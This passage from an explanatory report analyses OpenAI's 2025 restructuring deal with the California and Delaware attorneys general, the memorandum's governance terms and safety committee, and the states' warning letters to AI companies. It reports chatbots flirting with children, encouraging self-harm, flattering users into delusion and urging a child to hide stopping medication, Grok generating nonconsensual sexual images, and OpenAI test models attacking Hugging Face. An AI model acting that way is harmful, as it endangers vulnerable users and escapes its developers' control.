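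But the attorneys general had reasons not to carry out the threat. The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its interest in OpenAI's business. If a lawsuit had driven investors away, the charity that Jennings and Bonta were supposed to protect would have lost money too. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument about the mission, warning Bonta that without more capital OpenAI would fall behind companies with no charitable purpose, and that those companies might build AGI first.

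The investors' deadline also put pressure on others besides the attorneys general. OpenAI needed a new agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, and those talks took nearly a year. OpenAI announced that agreement on 28 October 2025, the same day Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection. The length of the states' review is therefore weak evidence of how much the review delayed the deal.

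OpenAI could also threaten to leave California. The AI boom had brought the state a great deal of tax revenue, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Bonta evidently thought the company's location was worth bargaining over, since he listed a commitment to stay among the concessions he had won.

Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape the review, though, because Delaware's authority did not depend on where the company had its offices. Bonta could also have objected if the charity tried to take its assets out of California during his investigation. The threat to leave would have put mainly economic and political pressure on him, because an elected attorney general would not want voters to blame him for driving away a major employer.

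In September 2025, while the two offices were still deciding whether to oppose the recapitalization, they also wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. OpenAI therefore had to answer questions about ChatGPT's safety from officials whose cooperation it needed to restructure.

### How much the nonprofit should have received

The nonprofit controlled the business and separately held a financial claim on its profits. Under the final deal, it kept control and exchanged the claim for about 26 percent of the new company. At a valuation of roughly $500 billion, that stake was worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent was worth about $135 billion.

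Jennings's announcement included none of the figures from her financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Whether the stake was fair depends on how much profit OpenAI would eventually have made under the old arrangement. According to the petitioners, the nonprofit would have received no profits for years and then only about 2 percent until Microsoft had collected $92 billion. A 26 percent stake was generous by comparison. But the nonprofit was also owed all profit above the caps, which would have been nearly all the later profit if OpenAI became as profitable as its leaders hoped.

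OpenAI had announced a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit on 11 September 2025, or 20 percent of a $500 billion company. The states may have bargained the stake up to $130 billion, since Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims. Or OpenAI may have given a round minimum in September.

In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman objected to the September figure. He proposed that OpenAI pay at least the difference between $500 billion and its estimated value with the profit cap still in place. By this test, $130 billion would be enough only if a capped OpenAI were worth at least $370 billion. OpenAI's complaint that the caps scared off investors suggests that its capped value could be much lower. However, the test credits the charity with all the value that came from making the company easier to finance, even though new investors would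 expect a share of it.

His better-known estimate of $30 billion was a price for control. The Markup dated it to October 2024, but the letter to Bonta is from 30 September. Buyers usually pay extra for enough of a company to run it, and Weissman put this control premium at 20 to 30 percent of the company's value. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion:

- At 20 percent, control was worth 0.20 × $150 billion = $30 billion.
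- At 30 percent, it was worth 0.30 × $150 billion = $45 billion.

Weissman considered $30 billion a minimum because the buyers would be turning a charitable project into a profit-seeking one, which should make control worth more to them. He wanted separate compensation for the profit cap. He also objected to OpenAI's proposal to pay its own nonprofit, which he called "paying themselves" in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025).

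A year later, the same percentages of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation would have put the price of control at $100 billion to $150 billion. If the nonprofit had given up control as well as its claim on profits, it could have asked for that sum on top of its $130 billion stake, for a total of $230 billion to $280 billion, or about half the company.

This suggests another reason for the May reversal, since OpenAI did not have to pay for control if the nonprofit kept it. OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit a sham and told Bonta it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. Even so, OpenAI would have worried less about the price of control if it had not expected the attorneys general to examine it.

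In January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both attorneys general to arrange competitive bidding for the charity's assets, Business Standard reported. OpenAI had said independent financial advisers would determine their value. An auction might have produced a more reliable price, but it could also have given control to a rival, with no assurance that the winner would put safety first.

The coalition asked Bonta to treat Musk's $97.4 billion bid as a minimum. The nonprofit's final stake was worth more than that, but only because OpenAI's valuation had risen. When Musk bid in February 2025, investors were reportedly valuing the company at $300 billion, so his offer was about 32 percent of its value. The same share of the later $500 billion valuation would have been about $162 billion. However, Musk was also trying to buy control, so his bid is not directly comparable with a stake that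 left the nonprofit in charge.

The stake has since become more valuable. In her closing argument at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

### What the petitioners did not get

The former employees and their allies got their main demand, that the nonprofit stay in control, but the coalition of California nonprofits did not get its own. Several other proposals failed or succeeded only in part.

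| Demand | Who made it | Result in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sue to halt the restructuring | San Francisco Foundation and its coalition | Both states agreed not to object |
| Transfer the charity's assets to independent charities | The coalition and Public Citizen | OpenAI's nonprofit kept them |
| Keep the caps on investors' profits | Not for Private Gain | OpenAI removed the caps |
| Give the nonprofit ownership of any AGI | Not for Private Gain | The nonprofit gets access to the company's technology; Microsoft keeps access through 2032, including to AGI |
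| Keep the promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Not for Private Gain | The company must use the principles of OpenAI's Charter, which contains the promise |
| Create an expert panel on AGI that reports to California | Public Citizen | Not among the commitments that Delaware announced |
| Hold competitive bidding for the assets | Musk's lawyer | The nonprofit exchanged its interest for shares without an auction |

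The states' lawyers argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That argument helps explain why they rejected the coalition's approach. If OpenAI had paid independent charities and then operated separately from them, as Blue Cross did, those charities would have had money but no authority over its models. Jennings's stated aims of putting safety first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly all required the nonprofit to survive.

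Jennings did not say in her announcement why she accepted the end of the profit caps. Investors wanted the caps removed more than any other change, so she and Bonta may have accepted this in return for stronger terms on control and safety. The nonprofit also received a large block of shares, which it could turn into money sooner than a claim on distant profits.

The coalition's members were not persuaded. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity told CalMatters that the for-profit business still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could sit on both boards. The coalition had asked for independent charities partly to prevent that overlap. Jennings secured only a promise that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the company's board.

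## What the October 2025 agreements require of OpenAI

OpenAI made its promises to California in a six-page memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. The first 21 of its 28 paragraphs cover OpenAI's structure and conduct. The other seven contain Attorney General Rob Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization and rules for handling disputes.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued her Statement of No Objection a day later on nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found that Delaware's has counterparts to 19 of California's 21 paragraphs on structure and conduct. It omits a promise to keep both headquarters in California and a paragraph about charitable assets there.

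The only parties to California's memorandum are Bonta and the nonprofit. OpenAI did not file the certificate of incorporation for the company, OpenAI Group PBC, until the day after the memorandum. The nonprofit was therefore promising how a company under its control would behave, and California may have to enforce those promises through the nonprofit.

### Who chooses the company's directors

The nonprofit controls the company through special shares called Class N common stock. While it holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them (paragraph 2). The nonprofit also has a 26 percent financial stake, but it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board, as the campaigner Catherine Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

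Investors can remove directors too, though not easily. Under the company's certificate, removal takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). When the deal closed, the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the arithmetic is:

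- The other shareholders have 100 − 26 = 74 percent of the votes, and about 90 percent of those votes (66.7 ÷ 74) must be in favor.
- Without Microsoft they have only 74 − 27 = 47 percent, which is too few.

Even if investors removed a director, the nonprofit would appoint the replacement. It will keep this appointment power as OpenAI issues new shares, although its blocking power will shrink.

Paragraph 7 gives the nonprofit a set of vetoes. The company needs its written approval to:

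- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate that states its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect the nonprofit's position, but the company can still set its budget, choose its chief executive and decide which models to train without approval. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, wanted the nonprofit to be able to appoint or fire the chief executive directly. Currently, the nonprofit would have to replace enough of the company's directors to get a board that would do so.

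The nonprofit has the appointment power and the vetoes only while it keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up the shares. Mowshowitz asks what would happen if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the board to do so. California would probably get notice, because surrendering the shares would change who controls the company, although the memorandum does not explicitly list a surrender as something that requires notice. The nonprofit's directors would also have to explain how giving up control served the mission. Paragraph 5 confirms that they owe duties to that mission and to the public, so an attorney general could sue them if they could not justify the decision.

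### The duty to consider only the mission

Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only its mission on "safety and security issues" and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally weigh its mission against profit.

OpenAI wrote this duty into the company's certificate of incorporation, using a section of Delaware corporate law that lets a certificate change how a board manages the business. The duty is in the same article as the mission, so the company cannot amend it without the nonprofit's approval. If the nonprofit approved a change, it might not have to notify California first, because the notice rule covers changes to "the PBC mission" and OpenAI could argue that the duty to put safety ahead of profit is a separate provision.

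Neither attorney general fully defined "safety and security issue." The term includes every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, so the release of a model with dangerous hacking capabilities would surely count. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the duty does not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as those about lobbying.

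The duty also leaves directors room to favor early releases. OpenAI has told Bonta that falling behind companies with no charitable purpose would damage its mission. A director who privately cares about revenue could therefore vote for an early release and give a reason based only on the mission. The real motive would be hard to prove in court without candid emails or minutes.

### The Safety and Security Committee

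The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety in "model development and deployment" (paragraph 9). The company and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right had to match the practice before the recapitalization.

OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority. But California is entitled to copies of the contract and any material amendments, so Bonta's office should know how far the approval right extends.

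Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI can rewrite that policy, so a committee bound by it would depend on the company's own judgment.

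The committee's authority over models still in testing is less certain. Overseeing development must include some say over how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but the strongest step paragraph 11 mentions is stopping a release. The committee could reasonably treat suspending a dangerous experiment as another way to reduce risk. OpenAI could answer that the attorneys general would have mentioned experiments if they had meant to include them. This ambiguity is important because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing.

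Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under paragraph 10, the chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, however, and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's other members may sit on both boards.

### If the committee and the company disagree

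Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that its own tests rate as acceptable, and Kolter thinks the model is unsafe.

1. **The committee votes.** The memorandum has no voting rule and no minimum size for the committee. OpenAI had previously named four members, CalMatters reported. If a majority of four decides, Kolter needs two colleagues to agree with him, and both may also be directors of the company.
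2. **The committee orders a halt.** The company must hold the model back, even though it is below the risk thresholds.
3. **The company's board objects.** It cannot complain about lost sales. It can argue that a delay would harm the mission, but the committee does not have to accept that.
4. **The company releases the model anyway.** That would presumably break its contract with the nonprofit, which could sue the company or replace its directors. Bonta could also go to court.
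5. **The nonprofit's full board sides with the company.** The full board set the committee's authority in 2024 and could presumably narrow it. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum sets no number of days and does not require the state's consent.

On paper, the committee can overrule the company's board, but the nonprofit's board might be able to overrule the committee. By autumn 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. If the committee overruled them at the company, these directors could raise the matter again at the nonprofit, though there they would owe their loyalty to the mission.

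OpenAI has no specific duty to tell either attorney general about such a dispute while it is happening. If the committee never votes to halt the model, the states have an even harder case, because Paragraph 11 allows the committee to order a halt but does not require it to. An attorney general would have to show that the committee's members had breached their duties to the charity.

### Independent directors

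Paragraph 14 of California's agreement, like Delaware's agreement, requires that within a year two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board. One of the two is Kolter. California's text says the other must be a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 or anyone serving by the deadline. OpenAI relied on the broader reading when it appointed a newcomer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026.

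A majority of the company's directors must be independent (paragraph 15). Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship that might compromise their judgment. But the company's own board decides whether a relationship does so.

Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, showed that whether most of OpenAI's eight directors were independent in October 2025 depended on who decided. Altman, as an employee, was not independent. OpenAI counted Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo as independent, but all three ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could profit from its success. If those three did not count, only four directors were independent, one short of a majority.

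The attorneys general addressed the overlap partly by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take an annual course on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers (paragraph 21). The course may help a conscientious director recognize a conflict of interest, but it does not remove the conflict.

Paragraph 13 may do more to make the nonprofit independent. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to staff, models and research for free, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this access to get researchers and computing power for its own safety tests. But the nonprofit would have to ask for them, and the researchers would still work for the company they were checking.

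### Teen safety, reports and meetings

Paragraph 12 is the only one about how OpenAI's products affect their users. It requires OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and releases AI. It does not mention parental controls, age checks or how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal user. OpenAI could probably comply by keeping the safeguards it already had.

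That is surprisingly little, given that Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots only the month before. The vague wording may not have weakened their position much, since any state can still sue over an unsafe product under consumer-protection law. But they gave up a chance to get specific safeguards while OpenAI needed their cooperation.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission (paragraph 17). This goes beyond Delaware law, which, as Not For Private Gain points out, does not require public benefit corporations to report publicly. But OpenAI can choose what to include, so it could describe medical research and free access to ChatGPT at length without mentioning a failed safety test.

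Bonta's office can learn more in private meetings. Senior company executives must be available every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (paragraph 18). OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The Safety and Security Committee has no equivalent duty, so an attorney general who wants to hear from Kolter would have to ask for him.

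### The 21-day clock

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes (paragraph 19):

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a change to its certificate that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

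Delaware's version covers all of these except the move. The notice period is only a day longer than the 20 days that California law already requires when most charities dispose of substantially all their assets. The rule mainly helps California by covering changes in control and mission that might not involve selling the charity's assets.

Suppose the nonprofit plans to let another company take control of OpenAI and emails its notice to Bonta's office at 6 p.m. on Friday, 4 December 2026. Because the notice arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on the next business day, Monday, 7 December. If the 21 days are calendar days, the nonprofit can consent on 28 December at the earliest.

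The notice period starts only when the notice is complete, meaning that it includes every material fact the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. If OpenAI leaves out the buyer's plans for the Safety and Security Committee and supplies them at noon on Thursday, 17 December, Bonta can argue that the nonprofit did not file a valid notice until then. On that reading, the earliest date for consent would be 7 January 2027. He can also ask for further information, but the memorandum does not pause the notice period while he waits for an answer.

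He can hire experts and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit, but only to review changes that require notice (paragraph 20). For example, he could charge the nonprofit for bankers to value a takeover, but not for engineers to inspect a model before its release.

Bonta cannot veto the takeover when the period ends. The memorandum mentions the cost of "making the determination" but does not explain what he would determine or what effect it would have. If he opposed the takeover, he would have to ask a judge to block it, probably by arguing that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duties. Lawyers who already know the company could seek an emergency order within three weeks, but an office starting from the beginning would have very little time.

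### What a court could do about a breach

Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both sides have accepted its jurisdiction (paragraph 24). Because the memorandum is not a court order, Bonta would first have to sue and prove a breach.

The memorandum sets no penalty. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the other side's loss, which would be hard to calculate if OpenAI published its annual report late or failed to appoint a director. A judge would more likely order OpenAI to keep its promise. How well that would work depends on the promise:

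| Breach | What a judge could plausibly order | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI publishes no annual report | Publish one | The report may contain little about safety |
| The nonprofit consents to a takeover without notice | Suspend the deal until the state has reviewed it | The deal may already have closed |
| The company releases a model that the committee has halted | Withdraw the model | The company is not a party to the memorandum, and users may already have copied or misused the model |
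| Directors let profit influence a safety decision | Decide again, considering only the mission | Proving what motivated them |
| OpenAI does too little to protect teens | Perhaps nothing under this agreement | No standard to measure its efforts against |

Bonta could also try to reopen the recapitalization. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out no material facts (paragraph 22). If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer applied. But investors have put in money based on the new structure, and a judge would be reluctant to undo it unless the deception was serious.

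OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent (paragraph 27). It remains in force after a stock market listing or the election of a new attorney general. But a later attorney general could agree to end it, and the nonprofit could make its most important paragraphs ineffective by giving up the Class N shares.

The attorney general also reserved all his rights (paragraph 28), and the memorandum does not settle either side's rights in other lawsuits (paragraph 23), so signing it gave OpenAI little protection from later cases. When Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack, he filed in San Francisco Superior Court but relied on other law, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

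The memorandum contains little that applies to that attack. It sets no risk threshold of its own and no standard for testing a model safely. A judge could not find OpenAI in breach just for failing to isolate its agents from the internet. Bonta would have had to prove that directors had put another interest ahead of the mission, or that the nonprofit had neglected its duty to supervise them.

### Most of the terms are about governance

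The table sorts California's paragraphs into governance terms, product safeguards and development limits. The Delaware paragraph numbers come from Not For Private Gain's comparisons.

| California | Delaware | Subject | Kind of commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Headquarters stay in California | Not about safety |
| 2 | 1 | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Governance |
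| 3 | 2 | Company and nonprofit share one mission | Governance |
| 4 | 3 | Company publishes and uses the OpenAI Charter | Governance |
| 5 | 4 | Nonprofit directors' duties to the mission and the public | Governance |
| 6 | None | Nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose; its assets in California | Governance |
| 7 | 5 | Nonprofit's vetoes | Governance |
| 8 | 6 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Governance |
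| 9 | 7 | Committee's oversight and approval right | Governance |
| 10 | 8 | Committee's chair | Governance |
| 11 | 9 | Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Governance |
| 12 | 10 | Measures to reduce risks to teens and others | Product safeguard |
| 13 | 11 | Free staff, technology and support for the nonprofit | Governance |
| 14 | 12 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit | Governance |
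| 15 | 13 | Majority of independent directors at the company | Governance |
| 16 | 14 | Conflict-of-interest rules and independent board committees | Governance |
| 17 | 15 | Annual public report | Governance |
| 18 | 16 | Regular meetings with the state | Governance |
| 19 | 17 | 21 days' notice | Governance |
| 20 | 18 | Experts at the nonprofit's expense | Governance |
| 21 | 19 | Training for directors on both boards | Governance |
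| 22 to 28 | Not compared | Non-objection, disputes, termination and reserved rights | Legal terms |

Of the 21 paragraphs on structure and conduct, 19 set governance terms, one sets a product safeguard, and none limits development. The committee could use its authority to create safeguards or limits, but the attorneys general did not specify any.

The closest thing to a development limit is OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. An attorney general could still cite the promise as evidence of what the mission requires.

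Governance terms suit charity law, and they stay useful longer than technical rules. A testing standard written in October 2025 would probably have needed revising within a year. The committee can respond to risks that nobody foresaw, but it can also decide to do nothing.

### Is the nonprofit really in control?

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory." He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, and he compared it to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company.

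OpenAI answers that the nonprofit has the legal power to do so. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This doesn't address Weissman's doubt that the nonprofit would use that power. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had explained what the committee was worried about and how much the delays cost.

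The experts CalMatters interviewed were less dismissive than Weissman but had similar doubts. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, found it unusual for a minority shareholder to oversee a company this way. He thought the terms were meant to give the committee a "pretty active role," but said their value would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent, because members influenced at all by profit would protect the mission less well.

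Obsolete reported that Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser, saw two "silver linings" in the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release. He thought less of the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors, because the two boards were then identical except for Kolter.

Hedley and his colleagues later called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but a significant downgrade from its previous structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. Many of the disagreements over the deal come from whether people compare it with the first plan or with the previous structure.

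Todor Markov, another former employee, considered the overlap between the boards less damaging than Hedley did. He is right that nonprofit directors owe a legal duty to the mission even if they also serve the company, and that the attorneys general can sue them for neglecting it. But an attorney general would need to learn of the neglect and then persuade a judge that it was more than a poor decision made in good faith.

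Jennings and Bonta defended the terms on similar grounds. In the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". She later warned that her office was willing to go to court for the public's benefit. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. The system they described depends on their own vigilance and that of their successors.

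The nonprofit's finances may, however, discourage caution. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more of them if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. The committee's members would not receive the money themselves, but one could sincerely believe that a richer charity would do more good, and so approve a model that a more cautious person would hold back.

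Mowshowitz, who considered the financial terms a theft from the public, was "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control. He thought they had "real teeth" on paper, particularly because the committee could stop a release without citing a specific justification. His main doubt was whether they would last, because Altman and the investors have a permanent interest in weakening the nonprofit's control. He expects them to keep trying, and the nonprofit will have to defend its control each time.

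## Warning letters on child safety and what companies did after them

The October 2025 agreements covered only OpenAI and contained almost nothing about how ChatGPT should treat its users. The attorneys general wrote to the whole industry on that subject. They sent four main letters in five months, about sexual conversations with children, deaths linked to chatbots, flattery that feeds delusions, and fake sexual images.

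| Date | Senders | Recipients | What they wanted | Reply due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general (42 states, two territories) | 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Put children's safety first; no itemized demands | No date set |
| 5 September 2025 | California and Delaware | OpenAI | Better safety measures, and information about the existing ones | None reported |
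| 9 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general (38 states, Washington, D.C., three territories) | The same 13 companies | 16 safeguards, including outside audits | 16 January 2026 |
| 23 January 2026 | 35 attorneys general (31 states, Washington, D.C., three territories) | xAI | An account of how it would stop Grok from making sexual images without consent | None reported |

### What a letter can do

A company can ignore a warning letter without breaking any law. If it does, the attorney general must investigate or sue to get anything from the company. The National Association of Attorneys General announced the August letter as a "proactive notification" and acknowledged that the coalition was not proposing any specific enforcement.

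A company that has received a warning letter cannot easily claim later that it was unaware of the problem. Many consumer-protection laws let a judge find deception without proof of intent, but reserve some penalties for willful violations. If a chatbot is still flirting with children a year after 44 attorneys general complained, the states' lawyers can show the judge the letter and argue that the company chose to let this continue. Proof that a company knew can lead to large penalties. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not, Newsroom America reported.

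Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee attorney general who helped lead the August letter, said in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that it is another matter when the people in charge adopt guidelines that authorize the harm. That difference narrows once a company has received a warning letter, because leaving a known fault unfixed is also a decision.

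Attorneys general can also build a record by citing earlier letters in later ones. In May 2025, many of them wrote to Meta about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. In August they cited that letter as evidence that Meta's latest failure was not isolated, and in December they cited the August letter.

A letter proves only that a company received an accusation, though, and a general letter to 13 companies is weak proof of what any one of them knew about its own product. Apple, for example, could fairly reply that most of the August letter was about Meta. Other events may also have put a company on notice already. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that Character.AI had marketed its chatbots to children despite knowing of serious safety risks, according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. Character.AI had received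 both the August and December letters, but by then the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide had already sued it.

### August 2025: Meta's rules for its chatbots

The August letter followed Reuters reports on internal rules in which Meta had approved chatbots that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight. The attorneys general also cited private lawsuits alleging that one chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide and another suggested a teenager should kill his parents.

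In the letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), the attorneys general argued that companies have a legal obligation to children "as consumers" because the companies benefit from children's use of their products. States later took this consumer-protection theory to court. The attorneys general told companies to err on the side of child safety and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," but they did not ask for any particular safeguard.

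The letter lists 13 recipients, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has repeatedly counted 12, including in its *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The discrepancy most likely comes from a shorter list that circulated with the letter. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) names 12 companies and omits Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. Tennessee's announcement names all 13.

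A day later, Bonta and 47 other attorneys general wrote to search engine and payment companies, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). They asked what the companies were doing to limit fake pornography of real people, which the companies' services indirectly help to spread.

### September 2025: California and Delaware write to OpenAI

Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington while still reviewing the company's recapitalization. They wrote to the company later that week, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

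The suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, in April 2025 and a murder-suicide in Connecticut were among the cases that prompted the letter. Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, claiming that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

Bonta and Jennings called the deaths "unacceptable." They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. All Global News' *Attorneys General Warn OpenAI* reported that they also asked for details of the company's safety protocols and governance.

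Less than three weeks later, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's recent actions (Bloomberg, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). The memorandum Bonta signed in October added no specific safeguard for teens.

### December 2025: sixteen demands

By December the attorneys general had a more technical complaint about chatbots' "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs, which they made in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025). In sycophantic outputs, a chatbot seeks a user's approval through flattery or agreement. Delusional outputs are false or misleading, and include a chatbot's claims to be a living person.

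The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn better ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement over truth. The attorneys general cited a May 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. That post is probably better evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk than the letter itself is.

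The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. In one reported conversation, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. They argued that such outputs could violate laws against deceptive practices and defective products, as well as criminal laws, such as those against giving mental health advice without a license.

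The attorneys general asked for product safeguards, including a warning that stays on screen while people type, conversations suited to a user's age, and direct notice to anyone exposed to a harmful output. They also asked companies to recall any product whose dangerous outputs could not be stopped. On governance, they wanted companies to keep revenue goals out of safety decisions, make named executives responsible for harmful outputs, and judge employees partly on safety. The demand closest to a limit on development was that companies test models for sycophancy before release.

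Some of these demands came almost word for word from proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier. Both documents call for a public log of incidents, a response within 24 hours to high-risk outputs, and disclosure of the changes a company makes to its training data. The states' lawyers probably borrowed the wording, which gave them technical demands that few of their offices could have written alone.

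### January 2026: sexual images from Grok

At the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to "undress" women and children in photographs. California opened an investigation in January. That same week, Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (a demand to stop conduct the sender considers illegal), according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Arizona also opened an investigation, according to Mondaq's *AGs Demand XAI Do More To Stop Grok Deepfakes*.

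Bonta was not among the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI on 23 January. They asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X stop Grok from editing their content. DoingItLocal's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general considered the images "a feature, not a bug," because xAI had used Grok's permissiveness as a selling point.

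By then xAI had met with a group of attorneys general and taken some measures. The coalition accepted that these seemed to have reduced the number of images but wanted assurance that the measures would last, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. It also said that putting the feature behind a paywall would not be enough. Among other things, it asked xAI to remove images at the request of the people in them, which the federal Take It Down Act would require from May 2026.

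### Which changes came from the letters?

Several companies changed their products within months of receiving a warning letter, but they also faced other pressure, often in the same week.

| Change | When | Earlier letters | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta stops its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teens | By early September 2025 | May and August 2025 | Press reports, Brazil's demand, Texas's investigation |
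| OpenAI announces parental controls and alerts about teens in distress | By early September 2025 | August 2025 | The Raine family's lawsuit |
| OpenAI announces a system to predict users' ages | September 2025 | August and September 2025 | The same lawsuit, a Senate hearing, two California bills |
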